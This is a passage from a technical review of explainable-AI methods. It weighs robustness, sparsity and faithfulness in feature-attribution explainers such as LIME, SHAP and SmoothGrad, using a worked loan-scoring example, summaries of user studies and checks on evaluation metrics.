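Suppose an explanation with only one non-zero weight has to switch from savings to income as the input changes. To switch gradually, it would have to shrink the savings weight to zero before the income weight could appear, so at some point all its weights would be zero, making it less faithful. It could instead jump from one feature to the other, which is less robust, or show both for a while, which is less sparse.

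The jump can occur even when the model and the underlying weights hardly change. Suppose LIME estimates weights of 1.01 for savings and 0.99 for income at one input, and the reverse at the next. If the explanation includes both features, it changes by 0.03. If it can include only one, it changes by 1.43, about fifty times as much. In general, if the last feature on the list and the first one left off both have weights near *a*, swapping them changes the explanation by about √2 times *a*. Near-ties among small weights therefore do little harm, and ending the list just before a large drop in the weights helps.

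Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suspected something similar in their tests on handwritten digits, where LIME was the least robust of seven explainers. They attribute this to its sparse explanations based on superpixels, patches of similar neighbouring pixels that LIME switches on and off together. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't vary the sparsity, and LIME's randomness and the size of the patches could also have contributed. If the explanation has one weight per pixel and a patch of 50 pixels loses its weight, 50 entries change at once, and the Euclidean distance between the two explanations is about seven times what it would be if only one pixel lost that weight. A direct test would be to run LIME on the same inputs with several values of K, the number of features it may keep, and check whether the explanations become less robust as K falls.

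Another option is to report the tie. *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (2025) addresses a related problem, how to choose variables for a statistical model when several carry nearly the same information. It recommends giving several stable models instead of one, and stating which features are "substitutes" that can be swapped to get an equivalent model. For the loan applicant, a similar explanation would be "savings or income, whichever is larger; they are almost equal". This is short and stays true when the order flips, but it is no longer a single vector of weights, so neither score applies to it directly.

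### What the theorem about sparse algorithms covers

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2012) proved in *Sparse Algorithms Are Not Stable* that a learning algorithm can't be both sparse and stable. Stability here concerns the effect of removing one training example, so the proof doesn't show that sparse explanations can't be robust to small input changes.

Let $L_S$ be the model that an algorithm learns from a set S of m examples, and let $l(L_S,z)$ be its error on a data point z. The algorithm has a stability bound $\beta_m$ if

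$$\bigl|\,l(L_S,z)-l(L_{S\setminus i},z)\,\bigr|\le\beta_m$$

for every training set S, every deleted example i and every point z. A useful bound shrinks as the training set grows. For ridge regression, which penalises the sum of the squared coefficients, the bound falls in proportion to 1/m. For the Lasso, which penalises the sum of their absolute values and so sets many of them to exactly zero, it doesn't fall at all.

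The same three researchers had already proved the Lasso case in *Robust Regression and Lasso* (2008), using duplicated features. Suppose again that the lender records income and taxable income. The two are equal for every past applicant except one, who had no income, a taxable income of 5 and a score of 0. To fit this record, the Lasso puts all the weight on income. Without that record, the two columns are identical, and the Lasso may put a weight of 2 on taxable income instead. Its prediction for that applicant then changes from 0 to 10, however many other records there are.

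A single record has this much influence because the penalty is the same however the weight is divided between the two columns. Weights of (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) all have an absolute sum of 2. Ridge regression penalizes the sum of squares instead, which is 4, 2 and 4, so the even split has the lowest penalty and one record among thousands can barely change it.

This is relevant to LIME because its original version uses the Lasso to pick the K features. In the worst case, deleting one of the variants that LIME generates could change which features it picks. A robustness test instead moves the input, which slightly changes all the variants and the model's outputs for them, and the theorem gives no bound for that. The proof also needs two columns that match in all examples but one. For text and images, LIME switches features on and off at random, so two columns are very unlikely to match that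 closely across thousands of variants.

The theorem also concerns prediction errors, and weights can change without affecting those. If income and taxable income are always equal, moving the weight from one to the other completely changes the explanation without changing the predictions. The theorem doesn't apply to the gradient either, because computing a gradient involves no fitting. When LIME's explanation flips between two neighbouring inputs, a near-tie between features accounts for the flip more directly than the theorem does.

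### Optimising several properties at once

Most explainers settle the balance between these properties implicitly, through their design. Tadesse and colleagues make it explicit by choosing the weights that minimise a combined loss. For a set of inputs $x_n$ with explanations $w_n$, one version is

$$\lambda_F\sum_n\|w_n-\nabla f(x_n)\|^2+\lambda_R\sum_{n,n'}S_{nn'}\|w_n-w_{n'}\|^2+\lambda_C\sum_n\|w_n\|_1$$

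The first term penalises gradient mismatch. The second penalises differences between explanations, where $S_{nn'}$ measures how similar two inputs are. The third penalises complexity, and the three λs set how much each property counts. A further term can reward smoothness, which here means that similar features, such as neighbouring pixels, get similar weights.

For example, two loan applicants on opposite sides of the tie might have gradients of (2, 0) and (0, 2) for savings and income, and a similarity of 1. With λ_F = 0.8, λ_R = 0.2 and no penalty on complexity, the best explanations are (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5). They are half as far apart as the gradients, and each has a mismatch of 0.71 with its gradient.

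The complexity term is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute weights, rather than the number of non-zero weights. Tadesse and colleagues choose it because it is easier to optimise. The count stays the same until a weight reaches exactly zero, so it provides no useful gradient for adjusting the weights. But the L1 norm is a poor substitute for the count when scoring explanations. It is 2 for the raw gradient, the smoothed gradient and an even split, although the first has one non-zero weight and the others have two. Halving all the weights also halves the norm but leaves the count unchanged.

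In the example with two applicants, the sparsity penalty shrinks every positive weight by λ_C/(2λ_F), stopping at zero. The smaller weight of 0.5 reaches zero when λ_C equals λ_F, and the explanations are then (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both are sparse again, but the remaining weight in each is half the size of the gradient's.

This way of making explanations sparse has an advantage over a cap on the number of features. If we apply only the shrinking to the raw gradients, two explanations are never further apart than the gradients were, because each weight shrinks to zero gradually. A cap keeps the surviving weights at full size and can create jumps that the gradients didn't have. So sparsity can reduce either robustness or faithfulness, depending on how the explainer achieves it.

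Tadesse and colleagues state that no explanation can maximise faithfulness, robustness, smoothness and low complexity together unless the model is linear. Under their definitions, even a linear model is usually not enough. For the model 2 × savings + income, the gradient (2, 1) is perfectly faithful and is the same for every input. But its L1 norm is 3, and only the all-zero explanation, which has the wrong weights, has a norm of 0. Linearity does remove the conflict between faithfulness and robustness.

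The conflict also depends on how faithfulness is defined. The paper's alternative to gradient mismatch is function matching, which compares the model's output with the sum of each weight times its feature's value. For the borderline applicant, the weights (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) give 4.51 + 4.49 = 9.00, and the model's output is 9.02. By this measure, a constant explanation that splits the weight evenly is almost perfectly faithful near the tie, and the conflict with robustness nearly disappears. But the test is very weak. If the applicant is 40, a weight of 0.2255 on age and zero on everything else gives exactly 9.02, although age has no effect on the score.

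### How SmoothGrad and LIME compare

The experiments compared the combined method with SmoothGrad and LIME on simple functions of three features, such as sums of cubes, sines or exponentials. Users of either explainer can set the amount of noise, δ. For some functions, more noise did not produce the tradeoff users might expect, in which explanations become more robust and less faithful. With the sum of cubes, more noise made SmoothGrad less faithful but no more robust. With the exponentials, more noise could reduce both robustness and faithfulness.

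Readers can check these results by hand. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation δ, the three functions have the following smoothed gradients.

| Function | Gradient | Smoothed gradient | Effect of more noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| sin x | cos x | $e^{-\delta^2/2}\cos x$ | More robust, less faithful |
| x³ | 3x² | 3x² + 3δ² | Equally robust, less faithful |
| eˣ | eˣ | $e^{\delta^2/2}e^x$ | Less robust, less faithful |

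For x³, smoothing adds the same constant to every explanation, so the differences between them stay the same. For eˣ, it multiplies every explanation by the same factor, which is 1.65 when δ is 1, so the differences grow by that factor too. Smoothing makes explanations more robust when the gradient goes up and down, as in the loan model or the sine, because the ups and downs partly cancel. When the gradient curves steadily in one direction, there is nothing to cancel. Dividing each vector by its length would remove the growth in differences for the single exponential, since smoothing changes only the scale.

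Tadesse and colleagues also tested two methods that optimise for several properties. One mixes existing explanations, so its results are limited by the explanations it starts with. The other, a genetic algorithm, repeatedly alters and selects explanations and returns a random assortment of good compromises. For most functions, only the new method covered the whole range of best compromises, which are those where one property can't improve without another getting worse. In a test on ten photographs, the older methods covered only one corner of that range.

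The new method's advantage is partly built in, because it minimises the same losses used to test it. The results still show how far the other methods fall short, and that increasing the noise isn't a reliable way to trade one property for another. They show less about LIME as people normally use it, because the version tested has no limit on the number of features, so the experiments don't cover what happens when LIME selects between nearly tied ones. The similarity is also set to 1 for every pair of inputs, so the robustness loss compares distant inputs as much as close ones, whereas a score such as max-sensitivity covers only nearby inputs.

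The choice of λ, which sets the balance between the properties, can change which feature a user sees ranked first. On the sum of cubes, the new method's top feature differed between λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.9 for 22% of inputs. Anyone who publishes explanations from such a method should also publish the λ they used.

### When smoothing makes an explanation more faithful

Yeh and colleagues found that moderate smoothing often improves robustness and faithfulness together. This seems to contradict the loan table, but their measure of faithfulness is infidelity. For a random change I to the input, it is

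$$\mathrm{INFD}(x)=\mathbb{E}_I\Bigl[\bigl(I^\top\phi(x)-\bigl(f(x)-f(x-I)\bigr)\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

The first part is the change in output that the weights predict, and the second is the actual change. Lower values are better.

Suppose we again vary the difference between the borderline applicant's savings and income by up to 0.5 in each direction, keeping their sum the same. Smoothing halves the gradient's infidelity, from 0.147 to 0.074. Moving money from savings to income lowers the score until the two are equal and then raises it, but the raw gradient implies that the score always falls. The lowest infidelity for a pair of weights that add up to 2 comes from 1.06 and 0.94, so the smoothed weights of 1.04 and 0.96 are almost ideal.

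Gradient mismatch and infidelity therefore rank the same two explanations in opposite order. Both rankings are right, because the more faithful explanation depends on the size of the changes the user has in mind. The raw gradient predicts the output perfectly for changes smaller than the gap of 0.02, while the smoothed gradient predicts it better for changes of several thousand dollars.

Yeh and colleagues also prove that the explanation with the lowest possible infidelity is a kind of average of Integrated Gradients explanations over all the changes of interest, in which larger changes count more. Their practical method is simpler and works for any explainer. It averages the explanations of nearby inputs, and SmoothGrad is a special case of it.

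Too much smoothing still makes an explanation less faithful. For an applicant whose savings exceed their income by 1 unit ($10,000), the raw gradient is exactly right for changes of up to 0.5 in that difference, so its infidelity is 0. Smoothing over a range of 5 in each direction gives weights of 1.2 and 0.8 and raises the infidelity to 0.053. It makes sense to choose a smoothing range close to the size of the changes that matter to the user, then check that infidelity has not risen.

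### Changing the model instead

The conflict can also disappear if the developer changes the model. Chalasani and colleagues studied this with adversarial training. For a model with a single layer, the effect is easy to see. Let y be the true class, coded as 1 or −1, w the model's weights and g an increasing function that turns a bad score into a loss. If the attacker who alters the training inputs may change every feature by up to ε, the loss becomes

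$$g\bigl(\varepsilon\|w\|_1-y\,\langle w,x\rangle\bigr)$$

The attacker shifts each feature by ε in whichever direction hurts the model most, so each unit of weight lowers the model's score for the correct class by ε. A feature is worth weighting only if its association with the correct class is strong enough to offset this loss. If ε is 0.1 and a feature's average association is 0.04, training tends to push its weight towards zero. In a model like this, a feature with zero weight also gets zero weight in an Integrated Gradients explanation.

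The proof covers only single-layer models, but the same effect appeared in experiments on deep image classifiers, for both Integrated Gradients and a version of SHAP designed for neural networks. Explanations became much sparser on average, with little or no loss of accuracy on ordinary test data. An L1 penalty on the model's weights did almost as well for logistic regression but much worse for deep networks, so a deep network evidently doesn't need sparser weights to have sparser explanations.

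There is less evidence for robustness. Chalasani and colleagues prove that for single-layer models, ordinary training with an added reward for stable explanations is equivalent to adversarial training, but their experiments with deep networks measured sparsity. Yeh and colleagues report that adversarial training can make gradient explanations both more robust and more faithful. A developer can reasonably expect all three improvements together, but should measure them on the actual model.

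*Robust Regression and Lasso*, which also proves the theorem about instability, similarly shows that fitting a linear model to withstand the worst possible noise in each feature, up to a limit $c_i$, is the same as adding a penalty of $\sum_i c_i|x_i|$, where $x_i$ is the feature's coefficient. If all the limits are equal, this is the Lasso. The Lasso is therefore robust to noise in the features but unstable when a training example is removed, so whether sparsity conflicts with robustness depends on the kind of robustness.

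These results come from replacing the model with one whose gradient changes less. The triangle inequality still applies to any fixed model. The lender could do the same by switching to savings + income. The gradient would then be (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) for everyone, and the mismatch and max-sensitivity would both be 0. But the score of an applicant with savings of 5 and no income would fall from 10 to 5. An auditor who has to explain decisions the old model has already made can't use this solution.

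### A reported frontier in clinical text

Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues (2026), in *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience*, report a "stability–sparsity frontier" for a language model that detects Alzheimer's disease from text based on patients' records. They trained a second network, the explanation optimiser, to combine six explainers into one vector of 512 weights. They also tested a sparse autoencoder, which converts the model's internal activity into a larger set of features. Only a few are active at once, and each is intended to have a single meaning.

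The next table gives average results for the Alzheimer's class. Sparseness is higher when the weight is more concentrated, so it isn't a count of non-zero weights. The instability score is a version of relative stability, and a lower score means a more robust explanation.

| Explainer | Sparseness | Instability |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation optimiser | 0.422 | 5.05 |
| Explanation optimiser with autoencoder | 0.267 | 1.62 |
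| Explanation optimiser with autoencoder and extra constraint | 0.399 | 5.44 |
| Gradient × activation | 0.328 | 5.61 |
| Gradient × activation with autoencoder | 0.204 | 5.63 |

Adding the autoencoder to the optimiser made the explanations much more robust and much less concentrated, which fits the idea of a trade-off. The rest of the table fits it less well. For gradient × activation, the autoencoder reduced concentration without improving robustness. The extra constraint, which pushes the explanations towards a common linear pattern across patients, removed nearly all the robustness that the autoencoder had added, although it is supposed to restore sparsity with a modest loss of stability. The constrained version did worse than the plain optimiser on both scores in the table, so it doesn't lie on the frontier for this class.

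The comparison doesn't include a faithfulness score, which makes the large gain in robustness hard to interpret. During training, the optimiser's output has to resemble a weighted average of the six explainers, which may itself be wrong about the model. The sparseness of the optimiser's output also varied very little within the Alzheimer's class (standard deviation 0.001, compared with 0.038 for gradient × activation). The optimiser may be consistent, or it may give almost the same explanation to every patient. In the second case, its low instability would be no more impressive than that of a constant vector.

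## Choosing the property that suits the user's task

Robustness, sparsity and faithfulness often conflict, so an evaluator has to decide which matters most based on what people will do with the explanation. Subhash and colleagues compare a loan applicant with a scientist who studies a model of protein interactions. The applicant needs a short list on which every feature makes a difference, because they may spend months acting on it. The scientist has time to read a long list and can discard wrong entries, but would never learn of a feature that the list left out.

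These arguments are plausible, but researchers rarely test them. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Nofshin, Brown and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey by Nauta and colleagues in which only around 20% of papers tested their evaluations on users. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviews 362 publications on automatic scores and still calls studies with people the gold standard. People rate the same explanation differently depending on the task, so ratings can't replace measuring what people can do.

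### Four kinds of explanation on three tasks

Most user studies compare explainers such as LIME and SHAP, which differ in many ways at once. Nofshin and colleagues instead built explanations to have particular properties. Each participant saw one of four kinds: faithful, sparse (two non-zero weights), robust, or both sparse and robust ("sparse-robust"). The robust explanations were an extreme case, because they were identical for every input.

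Participants played a doctor who treats aliens, so that nobody could rely on medical knowledge. The weights appeared as advice from an "alien researcher". In the first task, participants predicted the model's output, healthy or sick, from an alien's measurements. In the second, one measurement had changed, and they had to say whether the risk score would go up or down. In the third, they had to say whether a diagnosis had illegally used the alien's glow. Another group did the first task with a time limit, at a suggested pace of about 13 seconds per question.

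Before recruiting anyone, the researchers used small decision trees as stand-ins for users and had them learn each task from ten examples. They simulated 18 combinations of task, model and mental capacity, and chose four in which the kind of explanation made a clear difference. This gave 17 predictions that people would do better with one kind of explanation than with another. They then recruited 287 people online, of whom 156 passed the comprehension checks. Each person studied 10 examples with the correct answers, wrote down a strategy and answered 30 test questions. The median group had 10 people.

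| Task | Predictions from the simulation | All participants | Better half of each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot a forbidden feature | Faithful beats the other three | All three held | All three held |
| Answer "what if" questions | Robust beats the other three; sparse-robust beats faithful and sparse | Robust beat sparse, but had no significant lead over the other two | All five held |
| Predict the output | Faithful and sparse each beat robust and sparse-robust | Faithful beat sparse-robust | Faithful beat robust and sparse-robust |
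| Predict the output with a time limit | Sparse beats the other three; faithful beats robust and sparse-robust | None held | Sparse beat faithful |

Overall, 7 of the 17 predictions held for all participants and 13 for the better half. None was significantly reversed.

The result for forbidden features is the most convincing, and its cause is clear. The model often relied on glow only slightly, and the sparse explanations kept just the two largest weights, so they could show zero for glow even when the model had used it. One participant complained that the researcher "seems to think Glow was 0 even in the non-compliant examples". The robust explanations were the same in every case, so they couldn't show which diagnoses had used glow.

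For the "what if" questions, the model added a wave to a steady trend in each feature:

$$f(x)=\sum_d\bigl(w_d x_d+5\sin(20x_d)\bigr)$$

With a trend weight of 20, the slope at any one point is 20 + 100 cos(20x). It is negative for about 44% of inputs, although the score rises with the feature over any longer distance. In one question, such a feature fell by 15, so the trend lowered the score by 300, while the wave could change it by at most 10. The robust explanation led to the right answer because it listed the trend weights, whereas an accurate description of the slope at the original point would often have led to the wrong one.

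So the robust explanation was also more faithful for changes of the size participants had to judge. Another constant vector with the wrong trend weights would have been just as robust but useless, so the experiment doesn't show that robustness itself helps with "what if" questions. Some successful participants in the robust group ignored the explanation and worked out rules from the training examples. Nofshin and colleagues suspect that an explanation that never changes is easier to ignore, which leaves people free to look elsewhere.

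The comparison of faithful and sparse explanations in the prediction task also needs care, because both kinds had accurate weights and the "faithful" ones differed mainly in having extra non-zero weights. The model used only one of two features at a time, and a third determined which, so a sparse explanation could be completely accurate. To get a faithful explanation that wasn't sparse, the researchers replaced the zeros in a sparse one with weights of 0.6 or −0.6. By their own measure, the sparse explanations were slightly more faithful than the "faithful" ones, failing to reproduce the output for 4% of inputs instead of 7%. The simulation predicted no difference between the two kinds when there was no time limit.

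The clutter should have mattered more under a time limit. The paper's table shows no significant difference across all participants, but its text reports that sparse explanations beat faithful ones (p < 0.01) without saying for which participants. This must refer to the better-performing half. At least one of the 13 successful predictions must have come under time pressure, because the other three conditions contain only 12 predictions. The abstract describes the effect of limited mental capacity as confirmed with real users, but that confirmation comes from groups of about five people.

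### Small groups and selected participants

With ten people per group, a study can miss large effects. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, calculated that 50 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 8.6 percentage points. By the same calculation, ten per group would give that chance only if the difference were about 19 points, or nearly six of the 30 questions. Correcting for several comparisons, as Nofshin and colleagues rightly did, means the difference must be even larger. The ten predictions that failed for all participants may therefore still be true.

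Analysing only the better half creates the opposite problem, because a test that ignores this selection will find too many differences. Suppose two groups of ten are equally good at a task. If we pick five people at random from each, the chance that all five from the first group outscore all five from the second is 1 in 252. If we pick the best five from each, the chance is about 1 in 62.

The researchers had a sensible reason to look at the better-scoring half of participants. Scores in one condition clustered around 30 and around 15, the score expected from guessing, so an average describes neither cluster well. But analyzing only the better half shows which explanation works best for people who can already use it, and a lender can't choose its applicants by that ability.

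A safer method is to fix a passing score before the study. Someone who guesses on 30 two-choice questions has about a 5% chance of getting 20 or more right. The evaluator can count how many people in each group reach 20 and compare those counts. This keeps everyone in the analysis.

The comprehension checks had already removed 46% of the people recruited. Such checks are reasonable for comparing explanations, but the remaining participants' scores will overestimate how well the general public would do.

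The choice of models limits the conclusions too. Nofshin and colleagues deliberately chose models in which the properties conflict, and combinations in which the simulation had found differences. This was an efficient way to show that the best property can depend on the task, but it doesn't show how often the choice of property matters for an ordinary model.

### Whether fewer weights help

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports much larger experiments, with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model that used either two or eight features. Some participants saw the model's coefficients, while others saw only its prediction. All versions gave the same predictions for the apartments used to compare them, so only the presentation differed.

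In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw two coefficients were the best at guessing what the model would predict. Their advantage over the other groups that had a model was roughly 0.9 standard deviations, converted from the published test statistic. The second experiment, with 750 people and lower prices, gave about the same result. People who saw eight coefficients guessed worst, worse even than people who saw none. This is strong evidence that a short list can help people predict a model's output.

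The short list didn't help people decide when to follow the model. On ordinary apartments, participants would have done better on average by accepting the model's prediction. Those who saw two coefficients stayed no closer to that prediction than those who had an eight-feature model with hidden coefficients. A third experiment, with 1,000 people, measured how far they moved from their first estimate towards the model's and again found no significant difference.

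Seeing the coefficients also made people worse at noticing a serious error. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the coefficients corrected the overpricing less than people who couldn't, by about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.3 in the second. Showing two coefficients instead of eight had no strong effect.

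Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the coefficients distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. In the fourth experiment, with 800 people, a warning about the unusual apartment removed the disadvantage. The disadvantage was also absent in the third experiment, where people wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model. Designers who want users to catch errors should therefore try adding a warning, or asking for the user's estimate before showing the model, before they worry about the number of weights.

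*Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), a study of 340 participants, found that the complexity of an explanation had no significant effect on predicting a model's output or on changing it. Some participants saw linear explanations with either three or six non-zero weights. Others saw small or larger decision trees, or a mixture of both forms. The models judged wine quality or whether a mushroom was edible. The explanations agreed with the model on 90% of the test cases at either length, so the study compared lengths at equal faithfulness.

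The result may differ from the apartment study's because six weights is still a short list, or because the questions were different. Participants had to choose between two classes, for which a rough sum is often enough, whereas the apartment task required a price. The minimum was only 20 people per condition, so a moderate benefit could have gone unnoticed. *CoAX* (2026), which simulates how people reason from explanations, also found no consistent relationship between accuracy and the number of features its simulated users attended to.

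Two related studies varied the length of explanations made of if-then rules. In one of them, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan et al., 2018), each step up in length added 3.3 to 3.8 seconds to the response time, depending on the setting. Each new concept the explanation introduced added 4.6 to 8.4 seconds. Longer explanations also got lower satisfaction ratings. The changes affected accuracy much less, apparently because people took the time they needed to answer correctly.

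Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, also found that new concepts slowed people most, followed by length, and that repeated terms had relatively little effect. Some researchers had designed their rules specifically to avoid repetition, so they may have been optimising the wrong property. Readers were also slower when a new concept was defined explicitly than when it was left implicit, by about 12 to 15 seconds in the 2018 study. The explanations tested were rules, so these times don't carry over to lists of weights. But the results are a good reason to measure response time as well as accuracy, especially for people who work under time pressure.

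A short list doesn't guarantee a better decision either. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) describes an experiment by Amarasinghe and colleagues in which fraud analysts saw only the six highest-ranked features for each transaction. According to AIhub, a website about AI research, none of the explainers tested (LIME, SHAP and Tree Interpreter) improved the analysts' decisions. All the explanations were equally short, so the comparison doesn't show whether a longer list would have been worse. *Overlooked and Underutilized*, a November 2026 paper on explaining tables of data through typical examples, still calls for studies of how explanation size affects performance.

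### How much faithfulness people need

Even if faithfulness is the right property for a task, a higher score may make no difference to the user. Baer and colleagues tested this with 200 people and artificial curves of 200 time points. Each curve's class depended on whether it contained a peak or a valley, which was hidden among random ups and downs of similar size. A heatmap highlighted this peak or valley. In three of the four groups, the researchers moved the highlighted region sideways so that it covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of it.

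Participants had 20 practice questions with feedback and then 20 test questions. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

| Share of the right region covered | Average accuracy | People who could name the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was 0.76 standard deviations lower with a 70% correct heatmap than with a fully correct one, and 0.87 lower at 55%, so dropping below 70% made little further difference. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, as the data were compatible with anything from a small gain to a loss of 15 points. A developer who improves a faithfulness score from 0.55 to 0.70 may therefore not help users, while an improvement from 0.70 to 0.85 may help a lot. These exact levels apply only to this task and this definition of faithfulness.

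A sparsity score would have missed the problem, since the heatmaps in all four groups highlighted about the same amount of the curve. Participants' ratings of the explanations wouldn't have been reliable either, because they matched the participants' accuracy only in the group with fully correct heatmaps. People with a poor explanation evidently couldn't tell how little they understood.

This is a reason to be careful with surveys that ask people which properties they want. In *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025), learning experts rated consistent explanations as important, from 3.66 out of 5 for a private tutor to 4.8 for a school principal, and their trust in a model fell as its explanations diverged more. But Nofshin and colleagues cite a study by Jesus and colleagues in which fraud experts liked LIME least because its explanations varied least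 from case to case. Both reactions are understandable, since explanations that change for no apparent reason look unreliable, but an analyst learns nothing about the case at hand if the explanation is always the same.

### An applicant and a compliance officer

Suppose our invented lender now takes off a small amount for age:

$$f=2\cdot\max(\text{savings},\ \text{income})-0.01\cdot\text{age}$$

The lender approves a loan if the score is at least 10. The borderline applicant, aged 40, has savings of 4.51 and income of 4.49, in tens of thousands of dollars. The score is 9.02 − 0.40 = 8.62, so the lender refuses. The applicant wants to know what to change. A compliance officer wants to know whether the lender used age, which we assume is illegal.

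We can give them the gradient, (2, 0, −0.01, 0, 0), or the effect of increasing each feature by one unit, (2, 1.96, −0.01, 0, 0). A unit is $10,000 for savings and income, one year for age and time at the address, and one card for credit cards. We can also shorten either explanation by dropping its smallest non-zero weight. We again compute the max-sensitivity below over changes in savings and income within a radius of 0.1.

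| Explanation | Non-zero fraction | Max-sensitivity | Shows that more income would help | Shows that age counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.4 | 2.83 | No | Yes |
| Gradient, shortened | 0.2 | 2.83 | No | No |
| Effect of one unit more | 0.6 | 0.28 | Yes | Yes |
| Effect of one unit more, shortened | 0.4 | 0.28 | Yes | No |

The applicant should get the one-unit explanation. Earning $10,000 more would raise the applicant's score to 10.58 and secure the loan, but the gradient describes only tiny changes, so it gives income a weight of zero. The one-unit explanation is also ten times as robust, so it won't reverse if the applicant corrects a small mistake on the form. Leaving out age does no harm here, because the applicant is deciding what to change and can't change their age.

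These weights can still mislead an applicant. Adding them up suggests that an extra $10,000 in both savings and income would raise the score by 3.96, but the true increase is 2. The weights also don't show how much more savings or income would be enough. Either $6,900 more in savings or $7,100 more in income would bring the score to exactly 10. The lender could state that savings or income of at least $52,000 would be enough at the applicant's current age.

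Some evidence supports this format. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared feature weights, suggestions to change a feature to a single value, and suggestions that gave a range of values. Only the ranges significantly improved people's understanding of the model compared with no explanation. Bin Rawshan and colleagues also found that people who learned from linear weights changed the wine model's output in only 43.6% of attempts, even though the weights were the same for every wine and therefore perfectly robust. Their simulated users succeeded more often when they aimed further past the boundary. An applicant whose explanation only approximates the model should likewise aim some distance past the boundary.

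The applicant's version is unsuitable for the compliance officer. It is robust and reasonably sparse, but it leaves out the one feature the officer is looking for. A threshold of 5% of the largest weight would also remove that feature. For this reader, omitting a feature the model used is the worst mistake, so the full list is the better choice, despite its lower sparsity.

A non-zero weight isn't enough for the officer either, because a trained network would give age some tiny weight in nearly every decision. A zero weight can also mislead. If the lender refused everyone over 70, age would get zero weight for a 40-year-old, whether the weight was measured by the gradient or by the effect of being one year older.

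A better check is to rerun the model with different ages and keep everything else the same. For our applicant, the score falls from 8.84 at age 18 to 8.22 at age 80, so the lender would have refused the loan at any of those ages. Another 40-year-old, with savings of 5.10 and a lower income, scores 9.80 and is also refused, but would have been approved at age 20. Age decided the outcome only for the second applicant, even though both have the same weight for age, −0.01.

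## Testing the scores before using them to rank explainers

An evaluator can check without labels whether a score distinguishes real explanations from meaningless ones, and whether the order of the explainers depends on an arbitrary setting. The evaluator should do both checks before concluding that one explainer is more robust or sparser than another.

### Control explanations

The Quantus *User guidelines* recommend scoring a random explanation alongside the real ones. A simple way to make one is to shuffle a real explanation's weights among the features, with a new shuffle for every input. This keeps the weights' sizes and signs, both of which affect the score. With many features, two random vectors of positive and negative weights are almost at right angles, so they are about 1.41 apart after rescaling to length 1. If the weights are all positive and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the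 distance is only about 0.71. An explainer that returns only positive weights would therefore look better than a control with mixed signs, even if its weights were random.

A constant explanation gets a perfect robustness score because it never changes with the input. It is a useful control because a real explainer may be nearly constant. To check for this, the evaluator can measure how far apart the explanations of unrelated inputs are. If they are hardly further apart than those of neighbouring inputs, the good score may only mean that the explainer barely responds to the input.

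For a third control, the evaluator can shuffle the weights among the features, using the same shuffle for every input. In the loan example, the weight for savings might always go to the number of credit cards, and the weight for income to age. Every explanation is then wrong, but the robustness and sparsity scores are exactly the same as before, because the shuffle doesn't change the distance between any two explanations or the number of non-zero weights. This holds for any radius or threshold, so the evaluator needs a faithfulness score to detect the shuffle.

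Some faithfulness scores also fail when tested with simple controls. Rawal and colleagues compared seven explainers, including one that returned random weights, on four tabular datasets. They used two common scores, PGI and PGU, which add noise to some features and measure how much the model's output changes. PGI adds noise to the highest-ranked features, where a large change is good, and PGU to the lowest-ranked, where a small change is good. The random explainer ranked particularly well on both.

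### Does the order survive other settings?

The choice of radius can reverse the ranking, as it does for the loan applicant with savings $2,000 above income. With a radius of 0.1, the gradient doesn't change, while SHAP's weights change by up to 3.5% of their length, so the gradient is more robust. With a radius of 0.2, the gradient can flip, a change of 141%, while SHAP's weights change by up to 7%, so SHAP is more robust. The type of noise can also reverse the ranking. If savings are $1,500 above income, no point in a ball of radius 0.1 flips the gradient, but some points do in a box that lets savings and income each vary by 0.1.

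An evaluator who tries three radii, two types of noise, two ways of rescaling and three summaries has 36 possible results to choose from. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024, *From Flexibility to Manipulation*) showed how easily someone could exploit this freedom. They studied a faithfulness score that replaces an image's pixels in order of their weight and tracks how quickly the model's output falls. A lower score is better. They varied how many pixels to replace at a time, what to replace them with, and whether to normalise the weights first. These options were all common in published work and gave 18 combinations for each dataset.

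On MNIST, replacing pixels with uniform noise gave the gradient the best score, 20.23, and LRP the worst, 25.19. Using blur instead gave LRP the best score, 19.31, compared with 22.96 for the gradient. The researchers then searched the combinations for the one that most favoured a chosen explainer over the others. On a dataset of chest X-rays, they could make any of the three explainers score best.

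| Settings chosen to favour | LRP | Gradient | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explainer (starting settings) | 21.31 | 23.28 | 22.06 |
| LRP | 43.53 | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Gradient | 25.86 | 19.61 | 19.99 |
| KernelSHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | 19.55 |

The gradient and KernelSHAP are only about 0.4 apart in the last two rows, so that reversal may be partly chance. LRP's fall from first place to a distant last is harder to attribute to chance. On ImageNet, the gradient stayed first under all the chosen settings, though sometimes only barely. A ranking that holds even under settings chosen to change it is better evidence than a ranking from a single setting.

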